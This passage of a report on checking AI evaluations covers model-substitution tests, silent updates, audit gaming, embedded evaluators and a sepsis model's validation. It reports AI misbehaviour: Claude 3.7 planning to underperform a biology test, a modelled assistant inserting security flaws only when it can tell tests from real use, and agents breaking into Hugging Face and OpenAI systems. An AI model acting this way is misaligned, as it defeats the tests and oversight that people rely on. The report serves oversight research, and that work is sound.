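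A proof also cannot correct poor data. ZkAudit can be used to prove that a developer trained its model on the data it committed to, but it does not detect earlier tampering with that data. In the sepsis test, a proof could show that the system gave warnings for 183 of the 200 patients listed as having sepsis. The accuracy and completeness of that list would still depend on the doctors who read the records.

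Finally, a proof covers only the models and tests that the developer declares. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared activity as a separate task. The methods they consider include staff interviews and whistleblower protection, which are fairly simple to set up but work only if someone who knows about the activity is willing to talk or lies unconvincingly.

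## Confirming that the system tested is the system in use

The system customers use may not be the one the assessor tested. A company may enter one version in a test and supply another, as Meta did with Llama 4 on a public leaderboard. It may also change the model or its settings after the test. Even an unchanged system may behave differently when it detects a test.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. The laboratories measured correctly, but regulators learned little about how the cars ran on the road. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) treats the case as a precedent for AI. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on roads. Two Volkswagens that met the US limit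 for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory emitted up to 35 times that limit on the road. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggests that the equipment worked properly. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted using the test-detecting software in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

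### Comparing a model with a reference copy

Most customers use language models through a company that runs the model for them. That company can save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a compressed copy with less precise weights. A customer cannot detect this by comparing single answers, because the same model often words its answer to the same question differently. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. Even with the deliberate randomness in the models' answers turned off, the answers never matched exactly.

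Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers instead. The customer sends the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to a reference copy that it trusts. It then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token:

difference = average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the service's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

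Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two of the service's answers match at 14, and one answer from each matches at 9. The difference is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero. To check whether the 8 could be due to chance, the customer shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the difference, and repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference of 8 or more, the customer concludes that the service is running something else.

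Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models and on altered versions of them, some compressed and some watermarked so that software could recognise their text. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test in the median case caught an altered version 77.4% of the time. They then checked 31 commercial services selling access to four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity failed every test, and its copy of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

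Together AI passed every test, and Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, co-founded that company. Gao and colleagues disclosed this in the paper and published their code and data, so a sceptic can repeat the work. Compression, a watermark or a mistake in the settings could each cause a failure, so failing the test does not prove dishonesty. However, only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would alter the answers.

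### What outputs alone can reveal

Cai and colleagues had much less success with the same kind of test. It caught compressed copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. With larger models, if the service used the compressed copy for only one request in five, the test flagged the service about as often as it would wrongly flag one that used only the original model.

The difference between 77% and 20% matters a lot to a customer whose supplier passes. Suppose the customer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier is honest, and the test wrongly flags 5% of honest services. If the test catches 77% of altered models, a pass raises the customer's confidence to 81%. If it catches 20%, a pass raises it to only 54%. A flag is stronger evidence in both cases, since it lowers confidence to 6% at the higher detection rate and 20% at the lower one.

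Other checks on the text did no better at detecting compression. Software trained to recognise each model's style was right about half the time, no better than guessing, although earlier work had found it about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their own size or compression, the answers were reliable less than 5% of the time. Compression also barely changed exam scores. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test before compression and 77.8% after. A customer who cares only about such scores might reasonably accept the substitution, but nobody has shown that an assessor's safety findings would carry over to the compressed copy.

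A customer can learn more if the provider also returns log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Cai and colleagues found that these indicate which model is running much more strongly than text does, though they also vary slightly with the chips and software used. The customer needs its own copy of the model for comparison, so this method doesn't work for models with secret weights.

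A customer can usually tell from the output text alone if the provider has swapped in an unrelated model. To confirm the exact weights and settings, the customer needs the provider's cooperation, for example through secure hardware or a cryptographic proof.

### Resold access

Customers have the most reason to run these checks when they buy through an unofficial reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers do not sell them. It found these services in the code behind 187 research papers, so those papers' results may describe the wrong model.

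Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular resellers in late 2025. They asked each of the 24 a fixed set of questions and looked for the known model whose answers were most similar. Eleven matched a different model from the one the reseller claimed to sell. In a trial on models whose identity they knew, the method wrongly flagged 3% of genuine models and missed 5% of substitutes. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about one of the 24 if all had been genuine.

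The method is less convincing when it identifies which model was substituted. It matched "GPT-5" from two resellers to GLM-4, an open model with 9 billion parameters, yet those resellers scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should do far worse; another open model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 3% on the same problems. The method also matched one reseller's "GPT-5 mini" to the full GPT-5, which costs more. Some of these services probably altered their models or switched between several, and the method picked the closest model on its list.

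The most worrying result for a hospital was a drop in accuracy in a model that passed the identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly when Zhang and colleagues bought it from Google, but only about 37% when they bought it from any of the three resellers. They suspect that the resellers supplied the real model but reduced how much it reasoned before answering, to save money. The resellers' prices did not predict how much accuracy fell, so paying a reseller more would not have helped.

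*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that is cheap enough to repeat often. The customer asks a model to pick from a short list, such as a set of numbers or colours. Every model picks some options more often than others, and these preferences differ even between models from the same company. The customer asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the pattern of choices with a stored pattern from the official service. For the four models where Miao and colleagues calculated the price, the test cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time.

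The pattern can also reveal what share of requests go to a substitute. If the real model picks the number 7 in 40% of its answers and the substitute picks it in 10%, a service that picks it in 31% is probably sending about 30% of requests to the substitute, because 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%. In simulations that sent half the requests to each model, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 250 answers and less than 2 with 2,500.

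Miao and colleagues also changed a model's settings without replacing the model. Even minor changes, such as adding a neutral instruction, led the test to flag Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. After larger changes, the test flagged GPT-6 Sol every time. A customer therefore could not use a flag alone to accuse a reseller of fraud. The customer could still use a flag to decide whether an assessor's result applies to the service it is buying, because changing the settings can matter as much as changing the model.

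### Changes after the test

Comparing a system with the official service does not help if the developer changes the official service. Over the 19 months from May 2024, DeepSeek's release notes recorded ten different versions under the name "deepseek-chat", which customers used to request a model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, use this case to show that a model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek documented these changes, whereas a silent update alters how a system behaves without any public notice.

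Abraham and Bucknall checked whether outsiders could match the models that nine developers supply with the models in the developers' published safety tests. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one tested. For instance, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 names "gpt-5-thinking", while customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not connect the two. Anthropic came closest by stating that it tested the released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

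Linking the system tested to the system in use is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If an assessor records the hash of the version tested, customers can request exactly that version. This depends on Replicate reporting its hashes honestly.

Without a hash, customers can record how the system responds to fixed inputs, then repeat the inputs later and look for differences. This record is called a behavioural fingerprint. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 likely changes at 29 services. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of extra training. It would cost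 about $0.14 a year per service, compared with $146 for hourly use of Gao and colleagues' test. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only text and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

Among the companies that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, Chutes changed each service about 0.8 times a year and Fireworks 2.2 times. If changes came at random, a Chutes service would have a 45% chance of going a year without a change, and a Fireworks service 11%. The rewritten sepsis claim therefore lapses when the model changes, even if its year is not over.

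Not every change deserves a full new test, since a fingerprint may shift merely because the provider bought new chips. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers with different consequences:

- If scores on a fixed set of tests move past a threshold, refusals change significantly or a new dangerous ability appears, the developer must repeat the full evaluation.
- If answers to a large set of prompts drift past a threshold, it must update its documentation.
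- If it changes a part around the model, such as a filter, a search tool or the standing instructions, it must disclose this within a fixed period.

The disclosure rule would cover three incidents in 2025 in which someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as examples, and a developer could tune its system to stay within them. Outsiders may lack permission to check. Six of the nine developers have terms that ban benchmarking or could be read as banning it, so Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect good-faith testing.

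Changes are easier to detect in the sepsis system than in a chatbot, because the same software should give the same record the same score every time. The hospital could keep 200 old records and rescore them each month. A single changed score would show that the developer had altered something, but not whether the new version was better.

### Gaming regular reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. A developer that reports its own figures year after year has many chances to distort them. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a company that files 12 reports and an auditor that checks some of them against the true figure.

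Five audit plans were tested: one audit, an audit of every third report, four audits on random dates, an audit of every third report with at least 500 cases, and occasional audits that become constant after a suspicious gap. The company knew the planned dates in every row of the table except the last. The numbers are averages over 30 runs, and a run without detection counts as 12.

| What the company does | Reports filed before the one that exposes it |
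|---|---|
| Adds 5 points to every figure | 1.3 to 5, depending on the plan |
| Makes five estimates and reports the best | 2.3 to 2.7 under the three plans listed |
| Reports the figure from two periods earlier | 6.4 with an audit of every third report |
| Uses 100 cases instead of 1,000 when results are poor, and adds 5 points | 2 with the minimum sample; never under the other plans |
| Adds 5 points only when it expects no audit | Never |
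| Adds 5 points, but cannot find out the random dates | 1.3 |

A small sample can hide a false report because the auditor has to allow for chance. The auditor flags only gaps larger than 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the reported rate and n is the number of cases. Suppose the sepsis developer reports 90% when the truth is 85%. With 1,000 cases, the auditor allows a gap of 1.9 points and catches the lie, but with 100 cases it allows 5.9 points and misses it. More frequent audits would not help. Requiring a minimum sample would, but it would also flag small hospitals that honestly have few cases.

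The other lesson is that a regulator can publish its method for choosing audit dates but should keep the dates secret. That result follows partly from the simulation's design, since a company that is honest at every audit has nothing for the auditor to find. The data are synthetic, the simulated auditor always knows the truth, and the companies face no penalties. Burnat and Davidson do not claim to show how often real companies behave this way.

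### Systems that recognise a test

People wrote the software that detected the test in Volkswagen's case, but a system can also come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers bred digital organisms and tried to remove those that multiplied quickly. The researchers measured the rate only during certain periods, and the surviving organisms multiplied slowly then and quickly the rest of the time.

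Language models can also reason about their situation. In one test of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, the documentation stated that a high biology score would prevent the model's release. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers, then suggested that the exercise might really be a test of its ethics, and it submitted correct answers. An assessor could not tell whether it would have done the same without that suspicion. Kovařík and colleagues wrote in 2025, when models were far less capable than today's, that scores on tests of such awareness were "non-trivial but also not particularly impressive", and they expected the scores to rise.

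Their paper calculates how strong the evidence from a clean test result is under different assumptions. In its example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests, releases it only if it never writes insecure code in them, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before the tests, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it acts as if its goal were to insert security flaws after release.

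| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Flaws after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts flaws 1% of the time, whatever the setting | About 1 in 23,000 | About 1 in 23,000 | 100 |
| Cannot tell tests from real use, and picks the best rate for its goal | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Can always tell them apart | 100% | 50% | Up to 10,000 |

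The 37% comes from a trade-off between passing the tests and inserting more flaws. An assistant that inserts flaws at rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^1000 and then inserts 10,000p flaws on average. The product of the two is largest when p is 1/1,001, which gives a 37% chance of passing. Realistic tests therefore catch most misaligned assistants and limit the damage from those that pass, because a misaligned assistant can risk only a few flaws. If the assistant can always recognise a test, 1,000 clean results leave the company exactly as uncertain as it was before.

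Between these extremes, more tests may or may not help. Suppose that real use sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, and that the assistant behaves well whenever it doesn't see such a sign. It will then pass every test, no matter how many are run. If instead the tests usually contain signs that they are tests, running more of them raises the chance that one will look real and expose the assistant's bad behavior.

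Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating such simple models as descriptions of real systems. The calculation also assumes the worst about the assistant's goals. For the sepsis system, which only calculates a score, the greater danger is that its developer, like Volkswagen, makes it behave differently under test. The argument matters most for claims that a capable model has no harmful tendencies. An assessor making such a claim should report how closely the tests resembled real use and how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested. Evidence from real use, such as logs of a company's own staff using the model, is the nearest equivalent to testing a car on the road. It is available only once the system is in use, and it helps only if someone can recognise the harm in the logs.

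## Agreeing who may publish what: evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders can read the logs of a model's real use only if the company that built it gives them access. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, whose access is meant to be close to an employee's. These evaluators may learn a great deal, but they can tell customers and regulators only what the agreement with the company allows them to publish.

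### How publication terms change what a report is worth

In the earlier example of 100 good and 100 bad sepsis systems, 95 good ones and 10 bad ones passed an outsider's test, so a hospital could be about 90% confident that a system that passed was good. Now suppose that developers can redact reports before publication, and that for half of the 95 systems that failed, they can remove enough to make the report read like a pass. The favourable-looking reports then cover about 97 good systems and 55 bad ones, so the hospital's confidence should drop to about 64%, even though every assessor was honest.

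Assessors can fix most of this problem if they are allowed to add a sentence saying that the developer removed something important to their conclusions. The hospital can then set those reports aside and again have 90% confidence in a favourable report without such a sentence.

A veto, the power to block a report entirely, does a different kind of harm by making unfavourable reports disappear. A missing report is as hard to interpret as a missing test result. The favourable reports keep their value, because a veto doesn't turn any failure into a pass.

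### From written approval to limited redaction

OpenAI used to require outside assessors to get its written approval before they published their research, according to contract excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own results and the contract terms. OpenAI said that no payment depended on the results, and that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. But the approval clause it printed does not limit its grounds for refusal, so assessors had to rely on that assurance.

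In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some control, but by very different amounts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of its inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face. A Reuters story carried by CNA describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up. A later Reuters story, also on CNA, covers a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI signed agreements with four more assessors, including METR, on 16 November.

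| Arrangement | Scope and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI, July and August: three researchers, six days | Seven agreed questions, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact anything non-public; METR could say whether important material was missing |
| Pilot at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August: one researcher each from METR and Redwood | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and OpenAI's own devices | OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a broad summary; the assessors could not independently disclose redactions |
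| Anthropic, first tier: includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | One narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; assessors can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier: six METR staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams can see | No veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge |
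| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November: six people, four months | Four agreed claims about subversion; selected models, periods and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI, agreed in November | OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with METR setting its own priorities | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
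| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed in November | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed in November | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings, after redaction |

The pilot's terms were the most restrictive on redaction. Readers of the public summary could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

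Anthropic's third tier allows the most. The METR staff have company laptops and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as the categories Anthropic can redact. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is too favorable to Anthropic, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't make them leave.

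### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR staff and one from Redwood to investigate, and on 29 July it agreed with them on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had and whether the agents tried to conceal what they did. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before as a template for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the break-in.

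The agreement excluded parts of METR's own template, such as how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for fixing the problem and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period under study. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks this intrusion is probably better evidence of how severe the incident was. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, he said the inquiry covered a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts".

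The time limit also affected the findings. OpenAI at first offered two days on site. METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and pointed out gaps in its draft reports. OpenAI then invited the team back twice and, on the last visit, supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team's view "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that it didn't understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. A report written after the first visit would have been much poorer, and OpenAI deserves credit for giving the extra days when it didn't have to.

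Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had lied.

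OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR also made changes after OpenAI commented on emphasis and tone. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the text says so. Readers who trust METR therefore don't have to guess what is missing, as they would have under the pilot's terms.

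METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, and OpenAI said it would use the lessons to support future investigations better. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, is less impressed. She argues that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, but outsiders still get access to those systems.

### What publication review removes

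Even a small redaction can remove the information readers most need. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download. The tests were supposed to show whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine.

One of the six urgent recommendations was that OpenAI give clear criteria for putting a model in its "High" capability category. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement, and later said that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. METR's write-up of the review initially compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft on this point. OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the comparison, and METR agreed.

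METR says the review left its conclusions unchanged, and it disclosed the edit in a footnote. Readers know the draft differed from the published paper, but not how. Of the six urgent recommendations, this was the only one that METR counted as just partly addressed.

The cuts to METR's report on GPT-5 seem to have mattered less. Lucas Sato of METR says they removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and that none of the cuts affected the conclusions.

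Anthropic removed much more from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR had studied about 11 weeks of internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

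According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that the redacted material included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. He adds that the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration is also missing.

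McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could also have shown other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. The second reason is serious, and a regulator might well have made the same cuts. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and an outsider cannot tell which reason accounts for any particular cut.

An assessor that sees the unredacted version of a report can judge whether the public version is misleading. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of its report on sabotage risk, so METR could compare them.

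Redactions also do not always protect a company from criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report and said that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the section relied on a survey with too small a sample. When a company allows a critical review to appear, readers have some reason to believe the favourable ones.

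### What employees may tell an assessor

Employees often know about problems that no document records. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. METR's November report, which McCandlish says is separate from the embedded arrangement, also drew on interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the figure is weak evidence of the real gain, but few outsiders would otherwise have known that staff believed this.

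Apollo's terms at OpenAI are much stricter. UA.News reports that Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes terms that allow Apollo to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

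Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a colleague switched off a monitoring system for a week. If Apollo has the logs for that week, it can check them for a gap and publish what it finds. If the week falls outside the agreed period, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI doesn't give it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant.

Checking what employees say before publishing it is reasonable, because they can be mistaken or hold a grudge. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend, because someone who wants to report a fault that managers would rather hide needs to do it without the managers knowing. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

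### When the report appears, and who comes back

Even a correct finding is of little use to a customer if it comes out after they have bought the product. METR published its Hugging Face report about six weeks after the attack ended, and the public summary of the pilot came out ten weeks after the work ended. METR's review of the February risk report appeared in May. Some delay is reasonable when a report describes a security weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet. If the agreement sets a maximum delay, the company has time to fix the weakness but can't hold the report back until after a product launch.

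The November agreements at OpenAI are too recent to have produced much. METR's list of publications on 23 November contained no report under them, nor did the selection on its front page on 5 December. Apollo plans two reports from its four months, one on training incentives and one on its remaining claims.

Assessors also have to consider whether developers will invite them again. METR wrote in its Hugging Face report that it was "consciously aware" that it might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions. It had made a similar admission about its spring assessment of four companies, so the pressure does not come from OpenAI alone.

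SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. It makes sense to try out an assessor before trusting it with more secrets, but this puts SecureBio under pressure to soften its criticism of the company deciding whether to expand its access. Anthropic could ease that pressure by announcing beforehand what an assessor must do to move up a tier, and by not making the tone of its findings one of the criteria.

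### Why companies want control

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The companies also worry that evaluators who have worked inside their offices will take what they know to a rival.

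Both fears have some basis. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes safeguards that include strict limits on which devices can connect to most of its services and permissions that control which models' transcripts each researcher can read.

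A publication clause controls only what an evaluator publishes. Secure computers, on-site reading and non-disclosure agreements better protect confidential information from thieves and from evaluators who change jobs, and a company can use all of them while leaving evaluators free to publish their findings.

Agreeing on what to publish is hardest when a fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI redacted some background on how it had trained and used the main model involved. Competitors would like to have that information, and so would anyone trying to work out why the model behaved as it did. No general clause can settle such cases. The best remedy is probably for the assessor to read the redacted passage, describe in general terms what is missing and say how much it matters.

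### OpenAI's September pledge

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the four assessors have very narrow scopes, only two seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's Slack.

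OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

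Both sides can be right, because access can be deep on one question and closed on the next. METR's freedom to set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run is valuable. But an employee can follow a problem from one project to another and ask colleagues about it informally. The agreements are a retreat from what Altman said. Mowshowitz largely agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and stresses that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an outside check.

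The argument became more bitter after OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was backing away from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

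Boise State Public Radio reports the three employees' concerns but not why OpenAI fired them. The concerns alone do not show that OpenAI fired them for supporting outside evaluation. The three know more than most people about how OpenAI treats outside assessors, but they also have a grievance against the company. Korbak's claims about the published terms are easier to believe because anyone can compare those terms with the pledge.

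### Whether six people can cover a company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team at Anthropic is large enough, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave something important unread. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other companies would copy it.

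Six people can find common practices by reading a sample of a company's records, if they can choose freely what to read. Suppose a company has 10,000 internal incident records, and 2% of them show staff overriding a safety control. An assessor who reads 300 records at random is almost certain to find at least one of these. If only five of the 10,000 show it, the chance falls to about 14%. A small team will therefore probably miss rare events, which may matter most for the most capable models.

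The calculation also assumes that the assessor draws the records from the whole collection. METR's terms at Anthropic come closer to permitting that than Apollo's at OpenAI, which cover only agreed claims, models and periods. Goyal and colleagues compare small numbers of embedded evaluators with a larger group of outside auditors, who would be more independent but see less. The outside auditors could test a model in many more ways, but they could not draw a sample without access to the company's records.

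## What a customer can check before and after buying

A hospital can usually sample its own patients' records without asking a developer, which an outside assessor can rarely do. Those records describe the kind of patients the hospital will use the system on. It can start with the cheapest check, asking questions, then test the system on old records, run it without using its output in care, buy it in stages and monitor it in use. If an early check goes badly, the hospital can skip the expensive ones.

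### Asking for the evidence

Besides the number of test runs, the hospital should ask for the details in the rewritten claim, especially how the developer decided who had sepsis and how early a warning had to arrive to count. The developer knows the answers, so a refusal to give them is a bad sign.

Both definitions would have helped buyers of Epic's sepsis model. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

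*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It gave warnings in 6,971 stays, about 18%, and only about 12% of those warnings were correct. A warning could have helped most when a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics promptly. The model flagged 183 such patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

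Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a doctor intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. When they counted every score up to the patient's discharge, the model had an AUC of 0.87 and caught 79% of cases. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the catch rate to 38%. When they also left out scores from after doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and the catch rate to 20%.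 The software and the hospital were the same throughout, so a seller could truthfully have advertised a 79% catch rate to a hospital that needed warnings before its doctors acted and would get them in only 20% of cases.

Epic replied that organisations using the model in other ways had published on its benefits for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe one such study in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. They consider it prone to bias because it identified sepsis patients by billing codes and because staff may simply have begun to notice milder cases.

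### How many local cases are enough

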